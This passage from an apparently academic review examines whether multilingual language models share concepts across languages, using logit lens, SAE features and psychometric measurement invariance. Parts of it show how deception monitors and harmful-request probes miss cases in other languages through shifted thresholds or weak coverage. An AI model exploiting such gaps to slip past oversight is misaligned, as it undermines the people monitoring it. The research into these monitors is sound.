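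The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The plain logit lens found the most English. A tuned lens, which first corrects each layer's activations to resemble those of the last layer, found mostly the language of the task. A method that groups activations by language and then assigns new ones to those groups also found mostly the task language.

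Each method has its own bias. The plain lens depends on an output step that favours English words. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it may detect the output language at too early a layer. The grouping method learns from texts in known languages and tends to recover the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which method is right, since nobody has an independent record of a model's internal language.

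Patching avoids this problem by changing the model's output. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) found sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other. They copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As controls, they copied in activations from a different sentence or activations averaged over many sentences.

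In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patches from runs that translated into English switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16. Patches from the wrong sentence worked as well as patches from the right one, so they carried the language but no particular content. Content appeared at layer 17. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with a patch from the same question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with a patch from a different question stayed near chance. The choice between languages other than English was settled only around layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

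Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model defaults to English before the content arrives. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) supports this by showing that two models were much easier to steer towards English than away from it, and that removing the signal for another language made them revert to English.

Saying that a model has a default output language is a weaker claim than saying that it thinks in English. A model could hold a language-neutral concept of water and tend to express it as "water" until a later layer selects "eau". This would explain Schut and colleagues' boat sentence, and it fits the experiments in which Dumas and colleagues changed concept and language separately. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) also cites evidence that shared representations are largely independent of the mix of languages in training. The default need not be English, since models adapted to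 Japanese default to their main training language, according to the survey of earlier work in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025).

At the other extreme, *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Qwen 2.5 3B builds English and Swahili versions of social concepts along separate pathways. Its evidence is that logit lens predictions for the two languages diverge as the layers get deeper. But we would expect this from any model that is about to answer in English in one case and Swahili in the other, even if the concept behind the words is the same.

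On balance, the evidence favours a shared representation that tends to come out in the dominant language. It is harder to tell whether that language also shapes the concepts, because a concept can be independent of any language's words and still have the same boundaries as the English concept. If a model represented "mizu" and "oyu" as the same substance, its concept of water would work in every language but still be closer to English usage than to Japanese.

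### Emotions in English and Chinese

Emotion words are a good place to look for lost differences, since languages group emotions differently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, used SAEs to study 26 emotions in versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each emotion they chose up to ten related words in English, and separately in Chinese, and collected every feature that fired on them.

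They then used the features to predict how people had rated 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for pleasantness and arousal. Features that appeared in both the English and Chinese collections predicted the ratings about as well as all the features did, and better than features in neither collection. Predictions were less accurate from one language to the other than within a language.

The shared features are less narrowly selected than they seem. In Gemma, the English collection had 8,249 features and the Chinese one 7,947, each about half of the roughly 16,000 available. Two random collections of these sizes would share about 4,000 features. Many of the features must respond to something other than emotion.

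Pleasantness and arousal are the dimensions on which human languages agree most, so a model that had lost the difference between two languages' words for anger could still predict both sets of ratings well. The drop in accuracy between languages might mean that the model keeps some differences, or that the Chinese and American raters used the scales differently. A more revealing test would use translation pairs that the two groups rated differently and check whether the features predict which word got the higher rating.

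### Features that fire in one language

Models do keep some features for particular languages. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages. For each feature they calculated the share of tokens on which it fired in each language, then rescaled the 15 shares to add up to 1. The entropy of the result,

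$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{15} p_k \ln p_k,$$

is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and 2.7 if it fires equally often in all of them. They also required a feature to fire on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the texts in its language, and less than half as often in any other.

Of about two million features, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and later layers. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had little effect on its predictions in most other languages. Many of the features track word endings, common phrases or style. A few, such as two Korean features for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, have cultural labels.

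Those labels can't be complete, because a feature that fires on 98% of Korean texts must fire on many that have nothing to do with King Sejong. Andrylie and colleagues warn that labels based on a feature's strongest examples can mislead. Their search also excludes the features that would matter most here. A feature for a concept that only Korean has a word for wouldn't fire on most Korean texts, so it would fail the 98% requirement. We therefore can't learn much from the figure of 540 about how many language-specific concepts the model has.

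### When invariance is the goal of training

Translation tests are informative only if wrong readings often fail them. In the earlier example, where wrong readings passed 30% of the time, five independent passes multiplied the odds that a reading was correct by 243. If, after training for agreement, wrong readings pass 90% of the time and correct ones 98%, five passes multiply the odds by only about 1.5.

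The middle-layer method that Han and colleagues tested shows how training can have this effect. For each sentence, with activation $h$, it minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(h, h_{\text{translation}}))}{\sum_b \exp(\cos(h, h_b))}$$

where the sum covers the sentences $b$ in the other language that the model sees in the same training step. The loss falls as a sentence moves closer to its own translation and further from the others. After this training, finding that a sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation mostly confirms that the training worked.

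The loss can reduce real differences in meaning. Pairing both "My hand hurts" and "My arm hurts" with the same Russian sentence about a "ruka" pulls the two English sentences towards the same point, which favours a model that distinguishes less between hand and arm. The distinction may survive in other layers or because other sentences require it, but the method does nothing to preserve it.

If training merges two of a model's states, an invariant reading may accurately describe the resulting model, but it isn't evidence that speakers share the concept. If only the reading is trained to agree, as with Bogdanov and Huang's invariant SAE, the model is unchanged and the agreement may not correspond to anything in it.

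Training can also make a model's answers agree across languages unintentionally. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training Llama 3.2 3B with rewards for correct answers to maths problems in Ukrainian. Accuracy rose from 54% to 71%, while the share of Ukrainian words in the model's written reasoning fell from 83% to 0.3% because it had switched to English. A model that switched in the same way on Chinese problems also solved more problems correctly in both languages. Switching to English does no harm in arithmetic, where the answers should be the same, but it could erase local answers to cultural questions.

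*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a similar dependence on English in agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Many of them translate a request into English before working on it. Removing the translation tool reduced agreement between languages, especially for models that had used it more. A model's consistency across languages did not predict whether it was correct.

Comparing separately developed models doesn't fully solve the problem, because they may have lost the same difference. Wan and Yu (2026), in *Semantic convergence in culturally loaded text translation by Large Language Models*, had four systems from American and Chinese companies translate the Confucian classics into English. They compared the translations of sentences containing each of 20 central concepts, such as "ren" (usually translated as "benevolence"), and the average similarity was above 0.73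 for every concept. Wan and Yu treat this as a measure of agreement, not accuracy, since all four systems could be simplifying "ren" in the same way.

A difference between languages that survives training for agreement deserves extra attention. In Han and colleagues' aligned models, the middle layers still kept the languages apart on cultural questions, although they merged them on universal ones. Scoring every such difference as a failure of the reading would discard some of the best evidence that the model still distinguishes between the speakers.

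## Criteria that allow concepts to differ between languages

A better criterion would count a difference between languages against a reading only if the concept is the same in both. Psychologists have a similar problem with translated questionnaires. If Norwegians score higher than Germans on a test of anxiety, they may be more anxious, or the Norwegian questions may be easier to say yes to.

Word counts can wrongly suggest that people's concepts differ between languages. *Beyond English* (Kučera and Mehl, 2022) reviews programs that estimate psychological traits by counting words from fixed lists, most of them designed for English. The English phrase "also in my cars" is a single word in Finnish, "autoissanikin", in which "-ni" means "my". A program that counted separate words for "my" would find too few in Finnish, even if Finns wrote about their possessions as often as English speakers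 do.

### Measurement invariance and its grades

An instrument has *measurement invariance* if people with the same amount of a trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI, gives the definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the trait, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of scores. The groups may differ in how much of the trait they have, but people who are equally anxious should have the same distribution of scores whatever their language.

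To apply this to a language model, suppose a text expresses a concept with strength $c$, and the reading of that text is

$$r = t + k \times c$$

plus some noise. The *zero point* $t$ is the reading when the concept is absent, and the *scale* $k$ is how much the reading rises as the concept gets stronger. Both may vary by language. Psychologists distinguish several grades of invariance.

| Grade | What must match between languages | What researchers can then compare |
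|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The reading rises with the same concept | Whether the concept is present in the model's activations at all |
| Same scale | Also $k$ | How much two texts in one language differ, against two in another |
| Same zero point | Also $t$ | The level of the reading, so one threshold works everywhere |
| Partial | $k$ and $t$, but only for some of the material | Levels, by relying on the material that matches |

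Partial invariance might mean that a reading of anger works identically in two languages for texts about theft but not for texts about envy.

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever its deception reading is at least 0.7, and it receives a plainly deceptive text with $c = 1$.

| Language | $t$ | $k$ | Reading | Alarm | Grade broken | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes | None | 0.7 |
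| Shifted language | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No | Same zero point | 0.2 |
| Compressed language | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | Same scale | 0.28 |

The monitor misses the lie in both of the other languages, although it would still rank that lie above an honest text in the same language. The compressed language has the right zero point, but it also fails the stricter grade, which requires both numbers to match.

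Noise makes the two faults easier to distinguish. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, plain lies and honest texts are five standard deviations apart in English and in the shifted language, and the AUC is almost 1 in both. In the compressed language they are two standard deviations apart, and the AUC falls to 0.92.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of damage in real probes. The probes estimate how likely a model is to solve a maths problem before it starts to answer. The researchers translated 3,000 English problems into nine languages and had each model try every version five times. For Qwen3-4B, the probe trained on English had an average AUC of 0.729 in the other languages, slightly below the 0.758 for probes trained in each language. But its predicted success rates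 were off by 12.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 for the probes trained in each language.

Rescaling the English probe's output reduced the error only to 9.9 points. But Paganelli and colleagues fitted one correction to all the languages together, which can't correct for values of $t$ and $k$ that differ between languages. A probe trained on a mixture of the ten languages, with no more examples in total, had an error of 4.3 points and a slightly better AUC.

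For probes that detect harmful requests, the difference between languages is closer to a pure shift in scores. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, report that the probes give lower scores in languages with little training text but still mostly rank harmful requests above harmless ones. A few labelled examples in the new language were often enough to find a better threshold.

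### What the scores alone cannot settle

If a deception reading averages 0.5 lower in one language than in another, its zero point may have shifted, or the texts may really be less deceptive. The readings can't tell us which. For any number $s$,

$$(t - ks) + k(c + s) = t + kc$$

so we can add $s$ to the strength of the concept in every text, lower the zero point to compensate, and get exactly the same readings. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, derive the same result for questionnaires. More data doesn't help.

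Psychologists usually handle this by choosing *anchor items*, questions that they assume work the same way in both groups. Here, a researcher needs at least two anchors to solve for the two unknowns, $t$ and $k$. Suppose the researcher assumes that speakers of both languages regard one text as completely honest ($c = 0$) and another as a plain lie ($c = 1$). If the readings in the new language are −0.5 and 0.5, then $t = -0.5$ and $k = 1$. A third text with a reading of 0.1 has a deceptiveness of 0.6.

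But if speakers of the new language consider the supposed plain lie only half as deceptive, $k$ is 2 and the third text's deceptiveness is 0.3. Both accounts fit all three readings exactly.

A bad anchor can also make good questions look bad. In an example from Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, five questions have true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in one group. A researcher who mistakenly uses the fifth question as the anchor will calculate shifts of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and will overestimate the group's average trait by 0.8. The three questions with no true shift now appear to have the largest shifts, and the fifth appears to have none. Both sets of values predict the same answers, so no test of fit will reveal the mistake.

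Researchers who don't know which questions are sound can assume that most are and choose the solution with the smallest total shift. If all the questions have the same scale, this amounts to treating the median shift as zero. The method recovers the right answer in Wallin and Huang's example, and Chen and colleagues prove that it works for questions with the same scale whenever more than half are sound.

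This assumption is risky for language models. If a model has seen little text in a language, all its readings in that language might fall by 0.5. The median shift would then be −0.5, and the method would treat the readings as sound and the concepts as weaker, even though the fault is most likely in the readings.

Anchors bring back the problem of ground truth, because a researcher needs reason to think that two texts express a concept equally before using them as anchors. Based on the evidence from humans, words for numbers, days and close relatives are the safest choices, but they don't help much in calibrating a reading of anger. If the reading is supposed to describe the model's own state, it isn't enough for speakers to agree that the anchor texts are equivalent, because the model also has to treat them alike.

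Paganelli and colleagues could avoid the problem because they had an independent measure of what their probes were meant to predict. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili, so a correct probe should give much lower values in Swahili. Nobody has a comparable count of how often a model is deceptive.

### When the wording determines the result

Even an instrument with the same structure in every language may not measure what its name suggests. In *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, Arnulf and Larsen (2020) studied a 45-item questionnaire about leaders that 2,513 people had answered. The 11 samples included Norwegians, Germans, Pakistanis and Chinese. Some respondents answered in their own language and others in English.

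The researchers used text-analysis programs to calculate how similar in meaning the English versions of the 45 items were, comparing every pair (990 in total). They then tested how well these similarities predicted the correlations between people's answers.

| Sample | Variation in the correlations that the English wording predicted |
|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 84% |
| Norwegians answering in Norwegian | 79% |
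| Chinese answering in English | 72% |
| Chinese answering in Chinese | 54% |
| Pakistanis answering in English | 43% |
| Pakistanis answering in Urdu | 11% |

The programs had no information about the leaders or the people who answered. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024), in *Measuring the menu, not the food*, illustrate this with the statements "It is raining" and "The lawn is wet". A program rates them as closely related, and people who agree with one will tend to agree with the other, in any language. The correlation reflects how the statements are related in meaning, not whether any lawn is wet. Similarly, a leadership questionnaire could have the same structure in many countries because its items translate well, even if leaders behave differently.

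The study concerns correlations between answers, so it casts doubt on the "same structure" grade but provides little evidence about zero points. Arnulf and Larsen go further than their evidence when they attribute most of the differences between samples to translation and reading ability. Their explanation is plausible for the Urdu sample, since a translator told them that many Pakistanis speak Punjabi at home and read Urdu poorly. But for the Chinese, they counted a pattern as cultural only if it appeared in both the Chinese and the English answers, and such patterns made up 5% of the variation. This rule excludes differences that exist only in the Chinese words, which are the ones that matter for translation tests.

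Language models learn mostly from text, so the concern applies to them even more directly. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared how six models arrange colour descriptions with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the arrangements for different languages scored 0.15 to 0.7 against each other, depending on the layer and model, and 0 to 0.2 against the map.

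The languages thus matched one another much better than they matched human colour vision. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a description like "dark green" covers many shades. The models also hold plenty of information about colour, since probes sorted colours with up to 96.7% accuracy. But agreement between languages doesn't prove that a model represents how colours look, because the agreement could come from how people talk about colours.

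### A test in four parts

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a good measure should agree with other measures of the same trait (*convergent validity*) and should not agree too closely with measures of different traits (*discriminant validity*). They recommended measuring several traits by several methods, since two questionnaires can correlate just because both are questionnaires.

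Agreement between languages is convergent evidence, but it is usually weak because the same probe is applied to translations of the same texts. It provides no discriminant evidence, which would show that the probe isn't tracking a different concept. For example, if a probe labelled "deception" actually detects money, comparing its output with a measure of money would reveal the error, but agreement between languages would not.

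A test that adds the missing evidence and allows concepts to differ would have four parts. For a reading of anger, they might look like this:

1. **Agreement where speakers agree.** Speakers of each language judge a set of texts independently. If both groups think that a man shouting at a thief is angry, the reading should be high in both languages.
2. **A predicted difference where speakers differ.** One group may describe a woman whose sister has won a prize with a word that covers both anger and envy, while the other calls her only envious. The researcher predicts from these judgments how the readings should differ, before looking at them.
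3. **No response to same-topic contrasts.** The reading should stay low for a man who is frightened of the thief, although the scene and the unpleasant tone are the same.
4. **An effect on the output.** Strengthening the direction should make the model's text angrier in each language, as local speakers judge it, without changing the subject.

The second part is the most important addition, and it depends on good human judgments. One possible source is *CULEMO* (2025), a collection of 400 events that people in several countries labelled with emotions. The German annotators marked 87% of the events as neutral, compared with 50.5% for the English-speaking ones. In the Amharic data, 29.5% of the labels were anger. Germans may react less strongly to these events, or they may be readier to choose "neutral", since the zero point can shift between groups of human judges too.

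Comparing the order of texts within each language avoids much of this difficulty. For two texts $X$ and $Y$ in one language,

$$r_X - r_Y = k(c_X - c_Y)$$

The zero point cancels, and as long as $k$ is positive, the order of the readings depends only on the concept. If Amharic speakers find $X$ angrier than $Y$ and German speakers find $Y$ angrier than $X$, a correct reading of their concepts should show the same reversal, which neither a shift nor compression can produce.

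Suppose a researcher finds 40 such pairs, which gives 80 orderings to get right across the two languages. A reading that followed each group's judgments would get all 80. A perfectly invariant reading would match one group and contradict the other on every pair, so it would get exactly 40, no better than guessing. Invariance would therefore lower the score on these pairs, whereas it raises the score on an ordinary translation test. The calculation assumes that $t$ and $k$ are the same for both texts in a pair, so the texts should be similar in length and use equally common words.

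A low score could still be the fault of either the reading or the model. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared models' answers with a study of people in the United States, Mexico and Chile. People in all three countries expressed positive emotions that bring people together more strongly than positive emotions that set them apart, but the gap was larger in Mexico and Chile. When asked to answer as people from these countries, most of the models had the largest gap for the United States. A reading from one of these models that matched Mexican speakers' judgments would be a poor description of what the model does, so researchers should first check whether the model makes the distinction in its own answers.

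In survey research, Christian Welzel and colleagues made a similar complaint about measurement invariance in 2021. They argued that traits that vary little between countries are more likely to pass invariance tests, while the traits most worth comparing fail. They would rather judge a measure by whether it correlates with other variables as theory predicts. Critics replied that such correlations are meaningful only if the measure is already comparable across countries. Under the four-part test, a difference can also count as a success, as Welzel argued, but each difference needs independent evidence.

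### Why a reading fails in another language

When a reading fails, the cause could be weak training coverage, a faulty reading or a real difference between the concepts. Each cause leads to different results on further checks. The table assumes that only one cause is present and that the researcher has already ruled out a simple shift by resetting the threshold.

| Check | Weak training coverage | Faulty reading | Real conceptual difference |
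|---|---|---|---|
| Same-topic contrasts in the original language | Pass | Often fail | Pass |
| New probe trained on local speakers' examples and labels | Also does badly | Does well | Does well |
| Readings of other concepts in the new language | Also worse, especially for rare words | Mostly fine | Fine unless speakers differ there too |
| Independent judgments by speakers | Same in both languages | Same in both languages | Differ in the direction the readings do |
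| The model's answers about the texts | Often wrong in the new language | Right in both | Right by each language's own standard |
| Further training on text in the new language | Gap shrinks | Gap remains | Gap remains or grows |

Checking with a new probe takes little effort and can prevent a serious misreading. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct subject-verb agreement in 17 languages, using one small multilingual model. In Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, the probes did no better than guessing even in the language they were trained on, with accuracies between 0.375 and 0.497. If one of these probes failed to transfer, that would not be evidence about how the languages' grammars differ, because the probe had learned nothing that could transfer.

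Models also differ by chance, so differences between languages need to be compared with a baseline, such as the disagreement between English-only models in *Double Trouble*. Karne's Serbian results are easier to interpret, because a gap between two scripts for the same words can't be a conceptual difference.

A recent dispute about harmful requests shows why several of these checks are necessary. Aziz and colleagues found good ranking of harmful above harmless requests in languages with little training text, and concluded that the models still represent harmfulness in those languages. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, replied that the harmless examples had been too easy to distinguish from harmful ones. They trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless requests, then with harmless requests worded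 like harmful ones.

| Language | AUC with ordinary harmless requests | AUC with similar-sounding ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B, and a second model gave similar results. In the easier test, request length alone had an AUC of 0.688, so a probe could partly rely on it. In the harder test, length had an AUC of 0.534, which is close to chance.

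The probe passes the harder test in English and fails mostly in languages with less training text, which suggests weak coverage of those languages. Balani and Panda also tried to rule out bad translations by translating the requests back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese did about equally well on this check, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

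Translation could still be part of the problem. Many of the similar-sounding requests depend on an English double meaning, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A literal translation can turn this into a question about killing, and translating it back into English would restore "kill" and hide the error. The probe's reaction to the translated request would then be correct, because the label assigned to the English version would no longer apply.

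The number of fragments the model splits each word into also explains some of the decline. Once Balani and Panda controlled for this number, the amount of training text no longer had a statistically significant effect, though nine languages are too few to separate the two effects. They didn't train probes on examples in Telugu or Amharic, so their results can't show whether the models lack the distinction in those languages or store it along a different direction. Their finding still weakens Aziz and colleagues' conclusion, because resetting a threshold can't restore a distinction that is no longer present in the scores.

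### Which parts researchers have tried

Researchers have tried most parts of this test on language models separately. Aziz et al. and Paganelli et al. examined zero points and scales, and Balani and Panda used contrasts with similar wording across languages. *Position* explicitly applies measurement invariance to models, but to compare them with people, using the example of a personality test that doesn't work the same way for both.

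Several experiments, including Nguyen and colleagues' work on negation, have tested effects on the output in more than one language. *The Score Is Not the Structure* also found that directions from one language could increase a model's preference for grammatical sentences in other languages more than random directions did. The size of this effect did not correspond to how much the languages' grammars differ.

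For emotions, Wu and colleagues came closest to combining the parts. They compared SAE features with separate English and Chinese ratings, and used some of the features to steer the models' writing. The models wrote sentences from 400 neutral cue words, and a separate classifier scored the emotion in each. Stronger steering raised the score for the intended emotion for all six emotions tested. But the researchers built separate steering directions for English and Chinese, so the experiment doesn't show that one direction has the same effect in both languages.

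None of these studies used speakers' judgments to predict where a reading should change and then checked whether it did. Most of the materials for such a test already exist. A researcher could rank events in *CULEMO* by the share of annotators in each of two countries who chose "anger", select events whose order is reversed between the countries, and compare the order of the readings in the two languages.
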